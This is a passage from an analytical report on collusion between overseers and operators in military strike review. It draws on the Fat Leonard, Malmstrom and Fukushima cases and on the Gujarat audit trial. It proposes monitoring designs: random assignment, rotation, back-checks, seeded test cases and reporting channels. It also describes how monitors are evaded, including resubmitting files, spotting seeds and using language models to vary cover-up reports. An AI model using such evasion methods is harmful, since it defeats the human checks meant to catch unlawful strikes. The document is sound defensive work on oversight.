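A bribery case in the US Navy is a clearer example of collusion. Leonard Francis, a Malaysian businessman nicknamed "Fat Leonard", supplied Navy ships in Asian ports. He overcharged the Navy by at least $35 million and bribed officers with hotel stays and prostitutes, according to the Associated Press's *Ex-federal agent sentenced to 12 years in Navy scandal*. While the Naval Criminal Investigative Service (NCIS) was investigating Francis, one of its supervisors, John Beliveau, gave him its files in exchange for cash, luxury travel and the services of prostitutes, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former NCIS Supervisory Special Agent Sentenced to 12 Years in Prison* (2016).

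Francis invited Beliveau to dinner, showed him an NCIS report that someone else had leaked, and asked what he thought of it. Beliveau did not report the leak. He later explained that he felt attached to Francis and "was afraid that the drinks and the prostitution would come out" (quoted in the Los Angeles Times, 2016). Soon after the dinner, Francis asked him for confidential information. Prosecutors said that Beliveau searched the agency's database for the files 14 times from 2011 onwards.

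The leaks warned Francis, and Government Executive's *Former NCIS Supervisor Gets Longest Sentence Yet in 'Fat Leonard' Bribery Case* (2016) reports that they also endangered witnesses who had agreed to cooperate because they believed their names would stay secret. A soldier thinking of reporting a cover-up has to consider the same risk, because a friend of the accused may work in the office that receives the report.

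Other NCIS agents eventually worked out that someone was leaking. They placed false reports in the database that the investigation was closing, and in September 2013 Francis flew to San Diego, where agents arrested him. Beliveau pleaded guilty, and in October 2016 a judge sentenced him to 12 years in prison and ordered him to pay the Navy $20 million. Francis received 15 years in 2024. The Navy moved the payment of port bills from ships to offices ashore, so that officers would no longer pay the contractors who entertained them.

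### Exam cheating among missile officers

At Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, colleagues of similar rank covered for one another. Crews there control nuclear missiles, and they took monthly exams, run by a support squadron, on subjects that included how to handle a launch order. PBS reported that officers passed the answers to one another from November 2011 to November 2013.

Investigators first suspected 100 officers and cleared nine. They found misconduct by 79, whom Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired* breaks down:

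| What the officer did | Number |
|---|---|
| Sent and received answers | 28 |
| Only sent answers | 4 |
| Asked for answers and got them | 9 |
| Received test information | 30 |
| Asked for answers but did not get them | 3 |
| Knew about the cheating and did not report it | 5 |

Seventy-nine people shared the secret of the test cheating at Malmstrom, and it might have stayed hidden without a drug investigation that began in California and led to officers at the base, according to Newstalk KGVO's *Nuke Test Cheating Linked to Flawed Leadership*. Agents then found test material on the officers' phones, as *9 nuclear missile wing leaders fired; commander resigns* (Harper, 2014) reports. The officers' choices about whether to report the cheating were not independent. Nearly all of them had cheated or tried to, so reporting it would have meant incriminating themselves, and each new participant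 had the same reason to stay silent. With an independent 2% chance of each person reporting it, there would have been about an 80% chance that at least one did.

The officers needed 90% to pass, but many believed that only a perfect score would earn them promotion. They were not cheating to hide that they couldn't do the job. The Air Force's investigation found that no commander took part in the cheating or knew of its specific forms. But it also found that leaders demanded high scores "while tacitly condoning" improper help, according to the Observer-Reporter. High scores made their units look good, so commanders had little reason to ask how so many officers did so well.

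The Air Force removed nine commanders at the base, and the colonel in charge resigned. It punished no generals over the cheating, the Flathead Beacon reports. It also made the exams pass-fail, which removed the reward for a perfect score.

The rule that two officers must act together to launch a missile relies on each being willing to stop the other, and the officers who shared exam answers had protected each other for two years. Their cheating does not show that two of them would conspire to fire a missile, since sharing answers is a much smaller wrong and a launch has other safeguards.

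### The regulators and the Fukushima plant

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power to Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, run by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), and three reactors melted down. The plant's main regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Japan's parliament appointed its own commission, chaired by the physician Kiyoshi Kurokawa, and gave it the power to demand documents.

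*The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission*, published by the National Diet of Japan in July 2012, blamed the accident on collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. The commission considered the collusion long-standing and the accident avoidable, according to Scientific American's *Fukushima Disaster Blame Belongs with Top Leaders at Utilities, Government and Regulators*. It also described the relationship between regulator and company as "regulatory capture", according to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*. The commission used both terms for the same people, and both have some support.

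There is evidence that TEPCO, which ran the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, had captured its regulators before the 2011 accident. Both had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the site could cut off all its power, but the regulators did not force the company to act. Neither side needed to bribe or threaten the other, because both had reasons to avoid a strict new rule. The regulators had long assured the public that the plants were safe, and the rule would have implied that their earlier approvals were wrong. TEPCO feared that it would interrupt operations and help people who sued the company.

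In one episode, regulators went beyond sharing the operators' outlook. The commission found that they had told power companies they need not plan for a long loss of all power, and had then asked the companies to write the justification. The commission obtained this evidence only after using its legal powers. Even so, it traced the disaster to the way the system was organised rather than to the incompetence of particular people, according to beSpacific's *Report*.

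In September 2012 Japan replaced its nuclear safety agency with a Nuclear Regulation Authority outside the industry ministry, and restricted the new authority's staff from moving back to ministries that promote nuclear power. The parallel with the Pentagon's AI office, now under the research chief, is fairly close, but the victims' political position is different. The meltdown forced Japanese voters from their homes, and their parliament investigated, whereas families who lose relatives to a foreign military's air strike don't elect the legislature that oversees that military.

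### What carries over to military AI

The ties between overseers and operators should carry over to military AI almost unchanged, but the evidence available to overseers is different. In Afghanistan, the patrol was often the only source for what had happened inside a compound, whereas an AI-assisted strike normally leaves a score, a model version and video. Those records help only if nobody edits them to make them agree, as officers did with the intelligence reports.

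Officers may also come to defer to software instead of people. Australian staff officers believed the patrols partly because the soldiers on them were risking their lives. A captain at a computer doesn't inspire that kind of trust, but a commander whose software has found hundreds of real rocket stores may treat doubts about its next recommendation as disloyal or foolish.

Language models could also make formulaic reports harder to spot. Brereton's team could see the same language in report after report. A unit that used a language model to write its reports could tell the lawyer in new words each time that a strike met every legal requirement. An inspector searching for repeated sentences would find none, and would have to compare each claim with the video.

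These cases cannot show how common collusion is, because they include only those that became public, some of them by luck. The absence of a known AI case is not very reassuring either. The earliest killings for which Brereton found credible evidence took place in 2009, and the public read about them in November 2020. If a cover-up of an AI-assisted strike in 2026 took as long to emerge, it would become public in 2037.

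## Making collusion harder and detecting it

The exam cheating at Malmstrom came to light through a drug case, and the Australian inquiry began with rumours that a sociologist happened to hear. Rather than rely on chance, an army can make collusion harder through how it chooses, pays and reassigns its overseers, and it can test them while they work to detect it. The best field evidence for such measures comes from research on factory pollution in western India.

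### The Gujarat trial

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its dirtier factories to have an outside auditor measure their pollution every year. Each factory chooses and pays its own auditor. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement over two years.

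The old system had formal safeguards. The regulator certified the auditors, could strike them off for false reports, and barred a firm from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row. But factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study. Many auditors probably skipped some of the measurements. For particulates, a form of air pollution, they reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit, while independent engineers found that 59% did. The auditors put 73% of their readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, low enough for a factory to pass but not so low as to look suspicious.

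The researchers drew 233 of the 473 factories at random for a new system, which had four parts:

- A random draw decided which auditor each factory got.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from technical colleges, which never audited this class of factory themselves, repeated a random 20% of the readings. Auditors knew the rate but not which visits the engineers would repeat.
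- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut that to about 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the arrangement must explain much of the lying. Some lying continued under the new system, where auditors put 39% of particulate readings just under the limit, while the engineers found 14% there.

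About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, mostly because the dirtiest factories had cleaned up their waste water. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punishes. It seldom threatens to close a factory that is slightly over the limit, but when a reading is more than ten times the limit, it threatens closure or cuts off the power in over 70% of cases. Honest reports therefore reduced pollution mainly at the factories the regulator was likely to punish.

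The trial cannot show how much each part contributed, because every factory in the new system got the whole package. The parts probably depend on one another. Auditors whom nobody checks can take a higher fee and still report falsely, and back-checks do less good if factories can still choose a lenient auditor. The new system cost about $1,300 more per factory, and the researchers tentatively estimated the benefits at $7,300.

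### What does not transfer to war

An engineer can return to a chimney ten days later and measure the smoke again, but a strike destroys the warehouse that a second overseer would need to examine. The second overseer can reread the file, but if the operator left out the video of the families, the second overseer won't see it either. For a planned strike, the second overseer can ask for a new drone flight before the attack, which is the closest equivalent to measuring the smoke again.

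The Gujarat reform also removed a motive that was mainly financial. Central pay does not address comradeship, which can lead a major to stay quiet about a captain even when the captain offers nothing in return.

Accuracy bonuses are also hard to copy. The researchers could compare two numbers for the same pollutant, but an army often does not know whether an approved target was right. If it paid overseers for agreeing with the back-checker, two people who made the same mistake would both earn the bonus. If it paid them for every refusal, they would refuse good targets. An army can safely reward accuracy only in cases where it knows whether the target was right.

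The trial lasted two years, and its designers warn that the back-checkers might start to collude with the auditors over a longer period. Wars can last longer than two years, and few people may have the necessary clearances.

### Choosing, paying and assigning overseers

The outside office that writes an overseer's evaluation and chooses her next post should also control smaller favours, such as her room, her leave and her seat on the flight home. Paying overseers more without checks would probably achieve little. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires in which higher wages reduced corruption only when an audit was fairly likely.

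Random assignment keeps the operator from picking a friendly overseer. Suppose two of 12 overseers would cover for the operator. If the operator can choose, every doubtful file goes to one of those two. If a computer outside the unit randomly draws one overseer for each file, the operator gets a friendly one one time in six. If it draws two and either can stop the strike, the operator needs both to be friendly, which happens one time in 66.

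Even when overseers are assigned at random, an operator can get around the assignment if he can withdraw a file and resubmit it until it goes to a friend. A resubmitted file should go back to the overseer who saw it first. The unit should not learn who has which file, or how quickly each overseer usually approves one. Competition regulators also restrict information that helps parties collude. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) recounts that the European Commission made container shipping companies stop announcing prices they might charge, because the announcements let them signal price rises to each other.

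The main side effect of choosing overseers at random is a loss of expertise. They may not know the town well enough to notice that the supposed rocket store is next to a bakery. The computer can draw from people who know the region, as long as the pool is too large for the captain to befriend everyone in it. Someone who works in the headquarters can't stay anonymous for long, so if a strike needs two readings, the second should go to a person elsewhere whose name the unit never learns.

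### Rotation

Regularly moving overseers breaks up relationships in which each side expects to repay the other later. *Staff Rotation* (Abbink, 1999) tested this with a game at the University of Bonn, after the German government ordered rotation in sensitive offices. A player acting as a firm could send up to 9 units of money to a player acting as an official, who received triple the amount sent. The official then chose between a neutral decision and one that gave the firm 20 more units, cost the official 6 and took 3 from each of the other 16 people in the room. Every accepted bribe carried a 0.3% risk that both players would lose all their earnings.

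Some pairs stayed together for 30 rounds. In other sessions, the computer formed new pairs every round. With new pairs, the average bribe firms offered fell from 2.93 to 1.65 units, and harmful decisions fell from 43.3% of rounds to 14.3%. Officials who accepted a bribe were also less likely to return the favour.

Later experiments mostly agree that rotation makes officials less responsive to bribes, but they differ on whether it deters the people offering them. *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* (Bühren, 2020) found that officials in both countries returned fewer favours to strangers. German firms also bribed less under rotation, but the change among Chinese firms was not statistically significant. In *Committed to reciprocate on a bribe or blow the whistle* (Špalek, 2020), rotation did not change the share of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted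 fewer bribes and made fewer harmful decisions. An army that rotates overseers should therefore expect operators to keep trying to corrupt them.

These games probably overstate how well rotation would work in a headquarters. Abbink's players never learned whom they were facing, while a new major hears about the captain from the woman she replaces. Rotation also doesn't weaken loyalty to a regiment or to the army as a whole. In Gujarat, auditors were making up readings even though the three-year limit was already in force.

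Abbink did not include the drawbacks of rotation in his game, and they can be serious. If an overseer needs six weeks to learn the region and the software, that takes up almost a quarter of a six-month tour and almost half of a three-month one. Replacing everyone at once would be worse, so tours should overlap. The outside office should also fix each tour's end date before it starts. Otherwise a commander can have a strict overseer moved early and keep a lenient one for another year.

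A force can get some of the benefit of rotation without moving anyone. It can randomly assign each overseer files from several units, so that she works a little with many captains instead of a lot with one.

### Outside auditors and split oversight

A force can use both permanent overseers, who know the unit, and outside auditors, who have less reason to protect it. Idowu and colleagues describe a version of this in large construction projects, where an outside "probity adviser" sits in on meetings about bids only to watch for side deals. In a targeting headquarters, such an adviser could attend meetings where operators and overseers discuss doubtful files.

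There is also a theoretical case for dividing the information between separate bodies. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) models regulators who may be willing to take bribes and shows that splitting their tasks and sources of information can limit the damage they do.

As an invented example, suppose the captain's penalty is 60 if either the video or an intercepted call shows that he ignored civilians, and 90 if both do. An overseer who holds both pieces of evidence can demand up to 90 to hide them. Now suppose one overseer holds the video and another the intercept, and neither knows what the other has found. Hiding the video saves the captain 60 if the other overseer has nothing or stays silent, but only 30 if the other overseer reports the intercept. The first overseer can therefore demand at most 30 if she wants to be sure he will accept.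 Because the state has a smaller bribe to outbid, it can keep her honest with a smaller reward.

Laffont and Martimort's result holds only when regulators make such safe offers. An overseer willing to risk a refusal may ask for 60. The advantage also shrinks if the two overseers share information, since each then knows what her silence is worth.

Splitting oversight has a drawback even when it works. Using a related model, *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators* (Martimort, 1999) finds that a firm facing two regulators gains less from its private information, but that resources are used less efficiently. The military equivalent would be a unit that hides less but has more valid strikes refused, because each of two offices rejects some for its own reasons.

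### Back-checks

Whoever rechecks an overseer's reviews should not see her verdicts before reaching their own. At the earlier rate of 200 files a day, a 20% sample is 40 files. At half an hour each, rechecking them takes 20 hours a day, which requires about four extra staff once leave and days off are included.

A 20% sample may not deter a single large favour, since a deal was worthwhile in the simplified model of collusion, with its starting numbers, until the risk of exposure reached 27%. Sampling works better against a long-running arrangement. If an overseer passes five bad files for a friend, the back-checker has a 67% chance of drawing at least one of them. If the back-checker recognises only half of the bad files he reads, the chance of exposure is 41%. A force can raise the chance of exposure where it matters most by back-checking every planned strike in a town and sampling the rest.

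The unit should know what share of its cases will be back-checked, but not which ones, as in Gujarat, and the checks have to continue after the announcement. Back-checks on planned strikes should finish before the aircraft leave, while they can still prevent deaths. To keep the back-checkers honest, a third body can repeat about 5% of their work, which here means two files a day.

### The two-person rule

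Nuclear forces use a two-person rule to stop one person from acting alone, not to prevent collusion. The US Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) requires at least two authorised people to be present during any task in "no-lone zones", which are certain areas around nuclear weapons, so that "a lone individual" cannot do something wrong or unauthorised to a weapon. In missile silos, the equipment helps to enforce the rule. According to The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*, crews have to turn two keys that are too far apart for one person to reach in the short time allowed.

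The Air Force requires both members of a two-person team to have passed a reliability screening and to know the task well enough to notice a wrong step promptly. Two people with only interim certification may not form a team, and the guard who controls the entrance may not team up with someone inside. If one person alone had the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, that is a reportable violation, even if nothing happened.

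This protects well against one person who is malicious, unstable or confused. That matters because a lone insider can be hard to identify even after they have acted. The Nautilus Institute's *Scenarios of Insider Threats to Japan's Nuclear Facilities and Materials* describes how someone drained the turbine lubricant at a Belgian nuclear power plant in 2014. The plant stayed shut for months, and investigators had still not identified the culprit when the report was published.

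But the rule assumes the two people do not conspire. Suppose one officer in 100 would take part in a forbidden act. If each officer's willingness is independent of the other's, both officers would take part in one pair out of 10,000. If the second officer goes along with a willing partner half the time, both would take part in one pair out of 200. This is one reason the Air Force also relies on coded locks and screening.

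The two-person rule is even weaker for strike reviews. Two signatures on a target file offer less protection than two keys in a missile silo, because a missile officer can see a colleague reach for the wrong switch. An overseer who calls a target a "rocket store" as a favour looks the same as one who does so in good faith.

### Protected ways to report

Junior analysts and clerks are often the people most likely to know about collusion. *The behavioural foundations of international anti bribery laws* reports that in an experiment with 2,506 people in nine countries, bribery fell substantially when a monitor who could report it was present. It attributes the fall to people expecting the monitor to expose them. A reporting channel may therefore deter collusion even if few people use it, provided that soldiers believe it works.

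People will not trust that it is safe to report collusion if reports go back to the commander, or if a friend of the accused works in the office that receives them, as happened in the Fat Leonard case. A force needs at least two reporting channels outside the command, preferably including one outside the ministry, and the staff of each need clearance to read secret files. Only a few named people should be able to see who made a report, and the system should log each time one of them views that information.

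An overseer who has already helped hide something needs another reason to come forward. Competition authorities offer leniency to the first company that confesses to a cartel. Idowu and colleagues cite the truck maker MAN, which avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a cartel of European manufacturers. A similar rule for strike reviews would make the major and the captain each wonder whether the other will confess first. It should cover the careless approval and the cover-up, but not a deliberate unlawful killing, since a murderer could otherwise gain immunity by naming an accomplice.

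Reporting channels also attract mistaken and malicious reports. A report should trigger extra back-checks before it affects anyone's career. If the checks find nothing, the overseer never needs to be told that someone accused her.

### Testing overseers with seeded cases

Back-checks depend on bad files occurring on their own, but an inspection office can also plant bad files, called seeded test cases or seeds. The economist David Rahman developed the underlying idea in 2012, which is that the person in charge secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it.

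Suppose an overseer normally stops half of the wrong targets she sees. The chance that she approves ten seeds (wrong targets planted as tests) in a row is (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024. If she approves all ten seeds submitted in one unit's name, bad luck is an unlikely explanation.

An honest overseer could pass ten seeds in a row by luck, and a large programme is more likely to have such a case. If the office tests 50 overseers on four units each, it runs 200 tests, and there is about an 18% chance that at least one honest overseer does this. Ten more seeds would usually show whether luck was the cause.

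Inattention is a more serious alternative explanation. An overseer who barely looks at her files and stops only 10% of wrong targets would pass ten seeds in a row about 35% of the time. The office can distinguish inattention from partiality by comparing her record across units. A careless overseer would miss seeds from every unit at a similar rate. If she passes all ten seeds from unit A but stops 12 of 20 from other units, partiality is much more likely than inattention, because the chance of all 12 stops falling on the other units' seeds would be only about 1 in 690 if the unit made no difference to her.

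| Unit A's seeds stopped (of 10) | Other units' seeds stopped (of 20) | Likeliest explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | She treats the units alike | Continue testing |
| 0 | 2 | Inattention, automation bias or too little time | Check her workload and which files she opened |
| 0 | 12 | Partiality towards unit A | Repeat with the unit names swapped |
| 10 | 11 | Someone in unit A may be telling her which cases are tests | Change how the seeds enter and look at her contacts |

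The swap in the third row matters because unit A's seeds may have been harder, perhaps with blurrier pictures. The office can give several overseers the same invented warehouse file, with unit A's name on half the copies and unit B's on the rest. If the overseers who see "unit A" are more lenient, the difficulty of the file can't be the reason. Even then, the leniency may come from capture, not collusion. Investigators need messages, favours or a witness to establish an agreement.

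The captain can also easily spot seeds, because he knows which files he prepared. If the major asks him about a warehouse he has never heard of, both of them will know it is a test. Some seeds should therefore enter earlier, as recommendations from the software, so the captain prepares the file himself. These also test whether he notices the error.

Testing is slow. If an overseer reads 16 files a day, split evenly among four units, and 2% of them are seeds, or invented targets, she needs about 125 working days to see ten seeds from one unit. At 5%, she needs about 50 days, but she spends one-twentieth of her time on invented targets. On a three-month tour, she would leave before the 2% rate produced a result.

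### Keeping seeds from becoming strikes

A seeded case is a deliberately false target record. Nobody should ever put one in the targeting database, because a copy could remain there after the test. The Minab school appears to have been in that database under a false description for years.

The Air Force has a similar problem with the tamper seals it uses on nuclear weapon systems. It requires training seals to be easy to tell from operational ones and forbids crews to use them as operational seals. But an overseer must not be able to recognise a seed, so the difference must be visible only later in the process, to systems and people she can't see.

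One safeguard is a filter between the review and the orders to aircraft. The inspection office numbers every file and keeps a list of the numbers that belong to real files. The filter forwards an approved file only if its number is on the list, and forwards nothing if the list is missing or damaged. This can delay real strikes when the system breaks down, which is acceptable for planned attacks on buildings.

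As a separate safeguard, the coordinates stored in a seed's file should point to an empty stretch of sea, even if the overseer's map shows a town. The mission-planning software should reject any target in that stretch of sea. Seeds should never use a real inhabited building, although a real school with a false label would make the most realistic test.

Suppose overseers pass 1,000 seeds a year and each safeguard fails once in 10,000 uses. With one safeguard, the chance that at least one seed gets through in a year is almost 10%. With two that fail independently, it is about 1 in 100,000. Different teams should build the two safeguards, because a shared software fault could disable both. The office should test them regularly with no weapons connected, and stop all seeding if either fails.

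People can also bypass both systems by talking. An overseer who has just approved a strike on a seeded warehouse may mention it to a pilot. The office should therefore tell her about each seed by the end of her shift, delete the file and check that every seed it inserted has been removed. It should not seed urgent strikes at all, because crews may act on a spoken approval within minutes. It can test those reviews more safely with recorded cases in a simulator.

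### Signs of collusion in the records

Inspectors can also look for collusion in ordinary records if they examine how each overseer treats each unit. Suppose back-checks find that 5% of a unit's proposed targets are wrong, and an overseer who usually stops half of wrong targets has approved 200 of the unit's proposals in a row. That would happen by chance about once in 160 times. If she refuses other units' proposals at the normal rate, the inspector should find out why.

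Identical wording is more suspicious when two people use it than when one person repeats herself. An overseer who reuses her own phrases may be tired or lazy, but if her reasons repeat a captain's sentences, including his misspelling of a village's name, he may have written them for her. It is also suspicious if their accounts of a failed strike match in details that each should have remembered differently.

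A lack of recorded disagreement is another sign. Two people who judge hundreds of blurred images should sometimes differ. If the log shows no questions, no returned files and no changed verdicts over several months, they may be settling their differences in conversation before they record anything.

Inspectors could also check whether estimates cluster just under a limit, as the Gujarat auditors' reports did. If strikes needed higher approval above a limit of ten expected civilian deaths, an inspector could compare the number of estimates of eight or nine with the number of 11 or 12. A cluster just under the limit might be innocent, since planners may have chosen smaller bombs to stay below it. Duflo and colleagues resolved the same ambiguity with independent measurements, which showed no such cluster. An outside specialist can likewise redo a sample of the estimates.

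### A checklist for judging an arrangement

An inspector should ask for a recent example to support each answer, because regulations describe only what ought to happen.

| Question | Good answer | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides which overseer gets a file? | A random draw outside the unit, with a log of resubmissions | Operators ask for overseers by name |
| Who controls her evaluation, next post, leave and travel? | An office outside the command | The host commander decides any of them |
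| When does she move on? | On a date fixed before she arrived | The commander can extend or shorten her tour |
| What can she open without asking the unit? | Raw video and source reports | Only the operator's folder |
| What happens when she objects? | The strike waits for a common superior, except in defined emergencies | Nobody can name a strike that an objection delayed |
| Do two overseers really check separately? | They have different sources and record their verdicts alone | They sit together and both sign |
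| Who repeats her reviews? | An outsider who does not see her verdicts, at a published rate | The unit picks the sample, or the last back-check was months ago |
| How does she do on seeded cases? | The office compares her results unit by unit | It keeps only an overall score |
| What keeps a seed from becoming a strike? | Two separate safeguards, both tested recently | Someone has to remember to remove it |
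| Can the unit change the records? | An outside office holds a hash of every record | The unit keeps the only copy |
| Where can a junior analyst report a cover-up? | Two channels outside the command | The report returns to the commander |
| Who acts on the findings? | A named official with a deadline, outside the command | A committee that has stopped meeting |
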